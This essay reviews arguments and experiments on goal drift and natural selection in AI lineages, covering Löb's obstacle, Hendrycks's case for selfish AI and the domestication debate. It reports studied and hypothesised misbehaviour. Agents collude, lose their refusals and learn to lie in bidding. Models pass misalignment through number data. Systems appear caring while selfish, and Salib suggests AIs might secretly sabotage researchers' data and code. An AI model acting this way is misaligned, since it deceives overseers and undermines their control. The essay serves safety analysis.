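The parent could avoid this by using a stronger system, *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses *T*. But that successor faces the original problem and can approve only successors that use something weaker than *T*. If the first system starts with ten layers of such axioms, its lineage uses them up in ten generations. Each generation might be faster than its parent but would accept fewer proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in some settings, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. They left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

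The obstacle does not show that goals must drift, because the successor in the example may be trustworthy even though the parent can't prove it. It also doesn't prevent self-improvement in practice, because systems can rely on tests instead of proofs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

Tests have limits too. For a system to make a billion modifications to itself with a 90% chance that none damages its goals, each modification can have at most about a one in ten billion chance of doing damage. No practical number of tests could establish that directly. A system may not need anything like a billion modifications, and if it made only a few large ones, each could have a higher chance of doing damage. But a long lineage needs a very low error rate at each step, and proof is the obvious way to get one.

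### Whether a careful system would refuse to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues, without using Löb's theorem, that an AI system has good reason not to build a more capable successor if it understands the risk. People worry about building more capable AI because they don't know how to make sure it shares their goals, and the AI system would face the same problem with its successor. Like Omohundro, Salib assumes that a system judges its successors by its present goals. But Omohundro thought that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless, and expected them to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

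Salib thinks a system would fail to pass on its goals if it gave its successor the same training objective it had itself, because systems don't necessarily learn to pursue the objective they are trained on. In one experiment he describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. It learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

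A system rewarded in training for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal. If it trains a successor on the same objective, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to care about casting instead. The successor would be better at the training objective but much worse by the parent's standard. The parent can't easily copy its own goal into the successor, because learned goals are spread across billions of parameters and nobody knows how to read them out.

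Exact copies would avoid the retraining problem, but Salib thinks they could compete with the original. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so a system trained to bend metal may come to care about the metal that *it* bends. Its copy would then care about the metal that the copy bends.

Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving themselves, and aligning a successor. He expects that order because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. A system of roughly human ability would then understand the risk before it could align a successor, so it would hold off on improving itself. Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

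The most obvious objection, raised in comments on a shorter version of Salib's essay, is that many improvements seem fairly safe. A system could use faster processors, build narrow tools, or run copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that some improvements carry less risk, but replies that they are also less likely to transform a system's abilities. That may be true of any single improvement, but it is less convincing for a long series, especially since each improvement could make the system better at checking the next.

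Evidence since 2024 weighs against Salib's prediction. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads some of the company's AI research, and part of that work presumably goes into Claude's successors, even though alignment remains unsolved. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that more capable AI poses to less capable AI. Perhaps current models can explain this risk but don't act on it, or perhaps they mostly do what people ask, as Boudry would expect, and have no strong goals of their own to protect. The evidence does not refute Salib's claim about systems with strong goals and the freedom to refuse, because nobody has observed such a system choosing whether to help build its successor.

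Even if most systems did refuse, some might not. A lineage that improves itself recklessly may lose its original goals but can still grow, and even a 10% advantage per generation would eventually let it overtake the cautious lineages. The original system would consider this a failure, since its descendants want something else, but its disapproval wouldn't reduce their number. Selection would therefore favour systems that put less weight on preserving their goals, as long as their improvements helped them spread.

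Salib compares this problem to an arms race but argues that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them at first. He also suggests that they might stop people from building more capable AI, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. This could delay a dangerous successor, but a group of AI systems secretly sabotaging human research would already be a serious loss of control. The sabotage would also have to keep working as the number of capable systems grew, and Salib concedes that cooperation might then break down.

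### Copying errors

If a lineage goes ahead without proof that its successors will keep its goals, small chances of error compound. If each successor has a chance *f* of keeping its parent's goals intact, errors are independent, and nobody repairs them, the chance that the original goals survive *n* generations is *f*^*n*.

| Chance of keeping the goals in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
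|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With a 1% error rate per generation, the original goals remain intact after 100 generations only 37% of the time. At the pace of AIDE², which kept a new version about every 27 hours, 100 generations would take less than four months. For trained models replaced every three months to a year, they would take 25 to 100 years.

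Checking each generation for errors can greatly improve the chance that the original goals survive. If each generation has a 1% error rate but people or other systems catch and repair nine errors in ten, the effective rate is 0.1%, and the chance of survival over 100 generations rises from 37% to 90%. The checker must know what the original goals were. A generation that compares its successor only with itself will treat any error its parent missed as part of the standard. Keeping a record of the first system's goals and testing every generation against it would avoid this.

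Goals may change gradually, rather than being either intact or lost as the calculation assumes. Suppose each generation shifts the balance between two goals by one unit. After 100 generations, shifts in random directions would typically leave the balance about ten units from where it started, because they mostly cancel out, while shifts in the same direction would move it 100 units. A steady bias that is too small to notice in any one generation may therefore matter more than larger random errors. Selection could produce such a bias by repeatedly favouring changes that help a system spread.

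If every successor keeps its parent's goals perfectly, goals don't vary within a lineage, so natural selection can't change them there. It can act only between lineages that started with different goals, by making some more common than others. A lineage whose goals are bad for people could still come to dominate, but only if someone created its first system with those goals.

If goals change too easily, selection also fails, because successful variants don't pass on what made them successful. Suppose each descendant has probability *f* of keeping the trait that gives 10% more descendants. While the trait is rare, the number of systems with it grows by a factor of 1.1 × *f* per generation relative to the others, so it spreads only if *f* is above about 91%. At 99%, it spreads almost as fast as with perfect copying, going from 1% to half of the population in about 55 generations instead of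 48.

So a lineage could be quite unreliable at preserving its original goals over the long run but still reliable enough for selection to work on new ones. Premises 2 and 3 are compatible at an error rate of 1%. They would be incompatible if systems preserved their goals perfectly and every lineage began with the same good goals, but that would require developers to get the goals right at the start of every lineage.

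### How experience changes what agents do

No one has measured *f* directly. The closest experiments follow agents for a few rounds and look for changes in behaviour. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents abandon what they learned in training when experience seems to reward something else. After each round, the program added the agent's past decisions and rewards to its next prompt, without changing the model's weights.

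In one experiment the agent solved maths problems and could either use a coding tool or reason without it. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units and unaided reasoning subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Han and colleagues first gave the agent some easy problems, where it rarely needed the tool, and then tested it on hard ones.

One version of a small model had been trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for using the tool. At the start, it used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems and got 59.2% of them right. By the fifth round, those figures had fallen to 17.2% and 45.2%.

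The process looks more like the agent picking up a bad habit from easy problems than adopting a new goal, though Han and colleagues describe it as a drift towards "self-interested" strategies. The drop in accuracy reduced the agent's reward by about 0.70 units per hard problem on average, and using the tool less often raised it by only about 0.20, leaving the agent roughly half a unit worse off. An agent that had come to care only about its reward should have kept using the tool for hard problems.

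Tool use also fell in the same model without the additional training, from 45.2% to 24.8%, so the effect isn't specific to aligned models. That model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. In GPT-4.1-mini, a larger commercial model, tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%. The training did make the model use the tool more at first, but that advantage was gone after five rounds of misleading experience.

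A second experiment is closer to the drift that matters for premise 2. Eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. The others kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents not to collude. When success required four colluders, untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time and GRPO-trained agents 35.7%. All the agents could see the others' past choices and the results, and over three rounds collusion among the trained agents rose again. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged collusion.

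Here the agents did abandon a rule they had learned in training when breaking it worked to their advantage. That counts as goal drift in the broad sense, which includes changes in the rules a system acts on. But there were only three rounds, and the change was in the prompt, so a fresh copy without the history would presumably go back to its earlier behaviour. A successor could inherit the change only if it received its predecessor's memory or trained on records of what its predecessor did.

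In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied agents that changed themselves in four ways: by retraining their model, storing memories, making and reusing tools, and reorganising their workflow. After a coding agent built up a memory of earlier tasks, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A customer service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for.

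These agents got worse at something their improvement process did not measure, even though they did not need to compete with anyone and nobody tried to make them less safe. The refusal result is more troubling than the tool result because it concerns harm to people and memories stay with an agent from one task to the next. Still, it is hard to say that the agent had acquired a new goal. An agent that has stored many examples of completed coding tasks may simply be more inclined to complete the next one. People could also inspect or delete a memory much more easily than a goal spread across a model's weights.

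### Inheritance through training data

A model can also pass a preference to another model through training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then trained another copy of the same original model on the numbers. After this training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

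The same thing happened with a more serious trait. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by recommending violence. Cloud and colleagues had such a model write numbers, then filtered out those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. Models trained on numbers from normally behaved models did so less than 1% of the time.

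The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers carry information only models with a shared origin can pick up. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on one model's outputs moves the other model towards it, whatever the outputs are about.

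Subliminal learning partly answers the earlier doubt about whether new models resemble their predecessors more than their competitors, since a model can pass traits to related models through data that would not affect a competitor's model. However, a developer's next model would not inherit traits this way if the developer trained it from new random weights. The effect is most relevant when people repeatedly retrain versions of one model on each other's outputs.

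Subliminal learning also makes drift harder to catch. Checking the training data for harmful content would not have worked here, because the researchers could find none in the numbers. But a well-behaved parent might also pass on its good behaviour this way, so subliminal learning is a reason to expect inheritance rather than decline.

### Repairing alignment failures

None of these experiments let people or AI systems correct the changes as they appeared, as a careful developer would try to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well AI can make such corrections. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic found ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than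 ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is good evidence against the idea that goals must get steadily worse as AI systems take over more of the work. If each generation became better at repairing its successors, the error rate could fall over time, and the calculation with a fixed *f* would be too pessimistic. Frontier models are harder to work on than small ones, but more capable AI researchers would also be better at repairing them.

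The main limitation is that all ten failures were known and measurable in advance. Checks for sycophancy would not necessarily catch a coding agent that gradually stops refusing harmful requests, and a test of refusals might miss a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under evaluation. In a lineage that repairs itself, earlier generations would also have produced the systems doing the repairs. If the goals of those systems had already drifted, they might be very good at fixing the failures people asked about but have little reason to look for others.

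## Why competition might select for selfish AI

Copying errors and new experiences could change a lineage's goals in any direction. Premise 3 is that competition pushes these changes in one direction by favouring variants that promote their own spread. Hendrycks gives the fullest argument for this. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would hold it back. Even if some developers built altruistic AI systems, he thinks less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

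### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks thinks AI meets Lewontin's three conditions almost automatically. He expects many different agents instead of one dominant system, partly because a varied group tends to make more accurate decisions than any single system. Unequal reproduction matters most to his argument because it determines which traits spread. Accuracy and low cost would help an agent spread, but so would merely appearing useful. A company is also more likely to keep an agent that is built into its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.

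He illustrates the process with a hypothetical story. Companies start by giving AI agents routine work and checking it carefully. After months without a mistake, they drop the checks to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as running a new marketing campaign, and give agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. Eventually AI systems run the projects that develop new AI systems, and people lose influence over the next generation of AI.

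Nobody in this scenario decides to give up control, and each step looks sensible to the company taking it. The companies' mistake is to treat an agent's good record under supervision as evidence of how it will behave unsupervised. But the scenario depends on checks costing companies more than the mistakes they prevent. A bank that lost a lot of money through an unsupervised agent would have good reason to bring the checks back.

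Companies would give their agents rules as well as goals. In Hendrycks's example, a responsible company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one says only "don't get caught breaking the law". The less constrained agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when this is profitable and nobody will notice. Hendrycks therefore expects it to do better, even if it rarely breaks the law.

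How much better an agent that breaks the law when it expects to profit does than a law-abiding one depends on enforcement and on the agent's judgement. Suppose a violation earns the company $1 million if it goes unnoticed and costs it $20 million if it is caught. The violation is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. An agent that always estimates this chance correctly can't do worse on average than the law-abiding agent, but one that thinks the chance is 2% when it is really 10% loses an average of $1.1 million per violation.

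Extra options can also be a disadvantage when other people know about them. A customer might refuse to share bank details with an agent that would steal whenever it could get away with it. The example is most convincing where violations are hard to detect and customers can't tell which agents would steal.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This behaviour can spread without the lions knowing anything about evolution. Hendrycks also counts helping close relatives as selfish, because it spreads the information that the helper and its relatives share. An AI system that sacrificed itself for its copies would be selfish in this sense.

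The definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. By that standard, a program that spreads because it diagnoses diseases better than doctors might be selfish too. Selfishness of this kind is much less alarming, though competition plausibly favours it. Premise 3 supports the rest of the scenario only if the variants that spread are bad for people overall, not just for the workers or products they replace.

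### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats give blood to members of their group that failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without reproducing. Hendrycks argues that none of the main explanations for such behaviour gives AI systems much reason to help people.

In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and gets help in return later. Suppose an AI system uses one unit of resources to help a person, and help in return is worth three. Helping is worthwhile if the chance that the person will return the help is above one in three. If the system becomes so capable that human help is worth only half a unit to it, helping isn't worthwhile even if the person is certain to return it. Hendrycks expects this to happen, and compares it to the way people rarely cooperate with ravens. *An Overview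 of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes the same point, and says that involving people in decisions would only slow AI systems down.

In indirect reciprocity, individuals with a reputation for helping get more help from others. Hendrycks thinks this would not protect people, because they would have little to offer AI systems. AI systems might care about their reputation with each other, but that would protect people only if AI systems also judged each other by how they treated people.

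However, people can have something to offer without being as capable as the AI. As long as they control the computers, electricity and money that AI systems need, they can reward the systems that help them. Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity therefore relies heavily on premise 5, that lineages stop depending on people. Even before then, as Lo and Zhao point out, reciprocity works only if the lineages that help people gain an advantage over those that don't.

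Kin selection explains help between relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For two exact copies of an AI system *r* would be one, so selection would favour help whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. People carry none of the system's inherited information, which makes *r* zero, and no benefit to them is large enough. Hendrycks states the rule with the inequality reversed, but he draws the right conclusion: kin selection would make AI systems favour each other over people.

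Group selection is the idea that cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones even when cooperating puts individual members at a disadvantage. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Group selection would protect people only if groups of AI systems that included people outperformed groups that didn't. Hendrycks thinks the groups with people would do worse once people added nothing useful. He also warns that cooperation within a group often comes with hostility towards outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

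More intelligent AI systems might also be more moral, but Hendrycks says this requires three things to be true, each of them uncertain: reason can discover which moral claims are correct, the correct ones are good for people, and AI systems will act on them. An AI system that tried to maximise total happiness might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. A system that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would have to avoid killing or deceiving people but might not help them flourish. AI systems might also fail to act on correct moral claims, as people do when their moral beliefs conflict with their interests.

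SciTechDaily reports that in a Carnegie Mellon University study, language models capable of reasoning cooperated less than models without this ability. This is a small reason to doubt that better reasoning makes AI kinder. But the study tested current models in experiments, which provides little evidence of what much more capable systems would conclude about morality.

Human concern for animals suggests that altruism can reach further than these mechanisms would predict. Many people try to protect wild animals that can never repay them, perhaps because the sympathy that evolved among people extends to other species. AI systems that evolved to cooperate with each other might similarly treat people well. Relying on this would be risky, though, because human sympathy has not prevented factory farming. Selection would also work against any concern for people that left an AI system with fewer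 descendants.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks does not think selfish AI is inevitable. He proposes combining several safeguards, since each has weaknesses that another might cover.

When developers set an AI system's goals, they could have it simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates represent different moral theories in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true. If utilitarianism had 40% of the delegates and two rival theories had 30% each, no group of delegates could impose its view alone. The utilitarian delegates might agree not to replace people with digital minds if the others agreed to make people's lives as good as possible.

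Other safeguards would work inside the system. An "artificial conscience" is a separate module that checks each action the system considers and blocks immoral ones. Researchers could also inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

Hendrycks also wants institutions that restrain whole populations of AI systems. He suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would stop any one of them from seizing power. The coalition would work only if no system were stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. He calls for governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and for companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove competitive pressure. He would also avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to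 control which systems spread.

Hendrycks's argument implies that safeguards that apply to a single system are the least reliable. If an artificial conscience reduces an agent's performance by a few per cent, companies that leave it out gain an advantage. A law requiring every company to include one would remove that advantage, provided governments could enforce it. On his account, better-designed agents are useful mainly if regulation or cooperation protects them from competitors.

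### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks summarised his paper in *AI and Evolution* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, EJT, objected that it overlooks the difference between two kinds of altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it increases someone else's fitness at a cost to one's own. It is altruistic in its motive if it comes from concern for someone else's welfare. Parents who love their child have an altruistic motive, but their care is selfish in the evolutionary sense because it spreads their genes. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money, and has fewer children as a result, has a selfish motive but behaves altruistically in the evolutionary sense.

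EJT thinks people are more likely to keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about them. If so, caring about people helps a system spread. Selection could then produce a population of AI systems that are all selfish in the evolutionary sense and sincerely kind. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness allows this because it concerns only behaviour. But he also writes that selfish agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which does not follow from the definition.

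The best reply is that people can select only for what they can observe. Volkswagen installed software in its cars that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road, so regulators who meant to reward clean cars rewarded cars that passed the test. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how societies punish aggression. Thousands of generations of punishment have not eliminated it, because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they might get caught. Similarly, if people copy AI systems that seem to care about humans, the resulting systems may actually care or may just be good at appearing to.

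EJT answers that a selfish system can fake concern only if it is patient, understands its situation and can deceive people. People might be able to remove selfish systems before they acquire these abilities, and would not have to catch every one. If a hidden selfish trait gives a system 10% more descendants, people can stop the trait from spreading by finding and removing slightly more than 9% of the systems that have it in each generation, by the same arithmetic as for copying errors.

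The share of selfish systems that people catch may fall over time, because the systems that escape are the hardest to detect and their descendants may inherit whatever allowed them to escape. A detection rate that is good enough at first could fall below 9% unless detection methods also improve. Selection against selfishness is therefore most promising early on, before systems differ much in how well they hide it.

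EJT also argues that caring about people need not put a system at a disadvantage. It could devote all its resources to copying itself while competition was fierce, and start helping people once competition eased. But until then it would treat people much as a selfish system would. Its descendants would also have to keep the intention to help all that time, despite the copying errors that build up over generations.

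Finally, EJT thinks Hendrycks underrates group selection. AI systems might be able to read each other's code, recognise which systems are altruistic and exclude the rest, which would protect cooperative groups from selfish intruders. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to cooperate with each other, but a weaker reason to expect them to help people, because a group can hold together even if its members are altruistic only towards each other.

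### Whether markets reward safer AI

Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read and check. Modern systems learn most of what they do from data, and even their developers do not fully understand them. Developers accepted this because learned systems performed better.

The history shows that companies will give up transparency for performance, but not that they have selected for selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what people want. The loss of transparency may matter more as a cause of the observation problem, because the less people understand a system, the more they have to judge it by how it appears to behave.

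Critics expect competition to improve alignment. Boudry argues in Human Progress that consumers want friendly, accurate AI, so companies have an incentive to provide it and will rush to fix a chatbot that behaves dangerously. Boudry and Friederich add that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits as long as people choose which systems to develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic instead of domineering.

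The incentive Boudry describes should be strong when customers notice bad behaviour and suffer from it themselves. It is weaker for behaviour they don't notice, such as sycophancy, which people may enjoy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts that a flattering AI could confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. The incentive may disappear when the harm falls on someone else. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that disinformation and deceptive advertising usually harm the public, while the organisations using the AI face consequences only if a court finds them liable.

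Competition between deployed agents may also be at an early stage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that developers and users create a selection pressure when they discard agents that perform badly, and that this pressure could become more relevant. Several recent experiments simulate such competition. The researchers chose what their simulated markets rewarded, so the results show what those incentives would do but not whether real customers create them.

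In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt.

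One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. At first, each market's charges cost the average agent slightly more than 200 units per round. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but used more tokens, so the market that charged for text favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator".

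No agent was trying to cheat anyone, since Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the payment rules or how they were doing, and the agents had no memory. In a third condition, where the program replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts alone did not make agents careless.

This is a clear example of selection for behaviour that keeps an agent in business but is useless to its customers. It is extreme because real customers would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where people check it, but note that in some fields people can't check it or don't bother. Traits that nobody selects for can also change for the better, as reward hacking did in the AIDE² experiment.

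*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested competition in which lying could help directly. Two agents bid for a contract, and the client choosing between them could not check their claims. Another model, given the true facts, counted the lies. When each agent made a single bid and its instructions did not mention deception, six leading models told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions. Giving them permission to deceive made them lie more but did not clearly help them win.

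Ying and colleagues then let each agent review a session and rewrite its strategy. When agents were allowed to deceive, the share of contracts won by one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more lies. The researchers call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that once most agents were deceptive, a few honest ones could not do better, but a single revision can't establish that. The result might also change if clients could check references or refuse to rehire a dishonest bidder.

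El and Zou trained two small language models to write messages preferred by simulated customers, voters and social media users. They told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version. The share of social media posts containing disinformation had the largest relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model. Most changes were much smaller. For example, the other model misrepresented products in 2.3% of its sales pitches before training and in 2.4% or 2.6% afterwards, depending on the training method.

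Human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 choices. The training therefore made the descriptions more persuasive, but a small rise in false claims is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. On social media, the same model got more engagement after training, while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one training method and to 5.5% with the other.

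## Human breeding versus uncontrolled evolution

Researchers designed the rewards in all of those simulated markets, so they were in effect breeding the agents. Premise 4 is that such human selection will not stop AI systems from becoming selfish. This claim is surprising because people have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. It could be true either because people lose control of which systems reproduce or because they keep control but select for the wrong traits.

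Boudry and Friederich think that people now firmly control AI's reproduction and that this makes selfish AI unlikely. They agree that AI systems competing without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues think that AI is moving towards that situation, and that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals even under human control. The debate took place in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), which published the paper on evolvable AI in April 2026, and a critical letter from Boudry and a reply in July.

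### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They object that these conditions are only a minimum, which very different processes can meet. They borrow a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who ranked evolving populations along several dimensions, from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. In a textbook case, copying is accurate but not perfect, a small change in design usually makes a small difference to success, and individuals succeed because of their own traits rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because, although some spread more than others, they do not mutate.

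AI development differs from textbook evolution partly because traits don't pass only from parent to offspring. A company can copy a good idea from a competitor's model, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers also make large leaps and sometimes start from scratch, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on people using some foresight to decide which variants to create and, above all, which to keep. Even if the variants were random, an intelligent selector could steer the process.

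The mixing of lineages is weaker evidence for their view than the role of foresight. Bacteria of different lineages pass each other genes for antibiotic resistance, which helps resistance spread. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that AI could evolve faster than living things, because systems could borrow useful code instead of relying on a lucky mutation. Sharing makes it harder to tell which lineage is succeeding, but a harmful trait can still become common.

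The framework is more useful against Hendrycks's inference from natural selection to selfishness. Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. He then predicts that AI will be selfish because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but say that the difference strongly affects which traits it favours.

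### What domestication does and does not guarantee

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the definition, since GPT-5 exists because its developer decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models.

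People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Like wolves, these dogs varied, passed on their traits and reproduced at different rates, but selection by humans produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry thinks companies, regulators and customers are selecting AI systems in the same way, so successfully that many are annoyingly cautious and sycophantic.

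Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich would count those systems as domesticated because people would still decide which ones to copy. Their argument therefore implies that AI will have the traits its breeders want, which is reassuring only if those traits are harmless.

It also assumes that breeders know what they are selecting. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people deliberately breed for a trait, from unconscious selection, in which they change a population without meaning to. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a 2026 paper on Darwin's work, explains that he gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in domestication, because natural selection inevitably continues in an environment that people have made. For example, a farmer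 who sows grain saved from the last harvest favours plants whose seeds stay on the stalk, even if the farmer hasn't noticed the trait, because seeds that fall to the ground aren't harvested.

A company that keeps whichever AI agent its staff complain about least could favour agents that hide their mistakes in the same way. The company would control all copying, so the agents would count as fully domesticated under the biologists' test. For premise 4 to be false, people must therefore control both reproduction and what helps a system get chosen.

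### Tierra and evolution without a breeder

Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario is roughly what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria for success. Variants become common if they spread and persist, perhaps by taking resources from others or evading removal.

The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago. It contained short programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no other goal. Parasites evolved that left out some of the resource-intensive copying steps and used what they needed from neighbouring programs, their hosts. The hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared, which exploited the parasites. Some programs evolved to cooperate, and cheats then invaded the cooperative groups.

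Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intention, as long as programs copy themselves, vary and compete for something scarce. It provides less evidence about how evolved AI would treat people, because Tierra had no people to exploit or please. Its programs could also do little besides copy themselves, so they had few ways to succeed by being useful.

A later platform, Avida, was closer to breeding. It kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded programs for solving logic problems. The Brighter Side of News reports that conflict evolved there too and, in experiments with hosts and parasites, repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions. So setting some of the rewards doesn't guarantee a peaceful population.

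Boudry accepts what Müller and colleagues say about Tierra but disagrees that present techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, but he points out that people chose its benchmarks. Müller and colleagues themselves say that such experiments mostly remain in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and that breeder scenarios are less likely to end in catastrophe.

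### Breeding for intelligence

Animal and plant breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect whether people can control the organism, such as milk yield in cows. AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, Müller and colleagues expect this to make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. People have controlled animals partly by being more intelligent than they are, and AI developers are trying to build systems that match human intelligence.

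Boudry's counterexample is again the chess program, which has improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But chess skill is of little use for escaping human control. An agent bred to write software also gets better at finding flaws in software, and one bred to negotiate gets better at predicting and persuading people. The example would be stronger if it involved a system with abilities like these.

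In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also repeats his argument that AI systems lack the lasting drives of evolved creatures, so being able to escape does not mean they want to. He says a language model left alone will do nothing forever.

This description fits a chatbot waiting for a question, but it fits less well for an agent told to keep a business running for a month. One reader commented under the essay that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that this period is growing quickly. A system can also cause harm without an evolved drive, because a person may give it a bad instruction or it may have learned something slightly wrong in training. The damage it can then do depends on its abilities, so breeding for intelligence makes mistakes elsewhere in the breeding programme more harmful, even if it creates no desire to escape.

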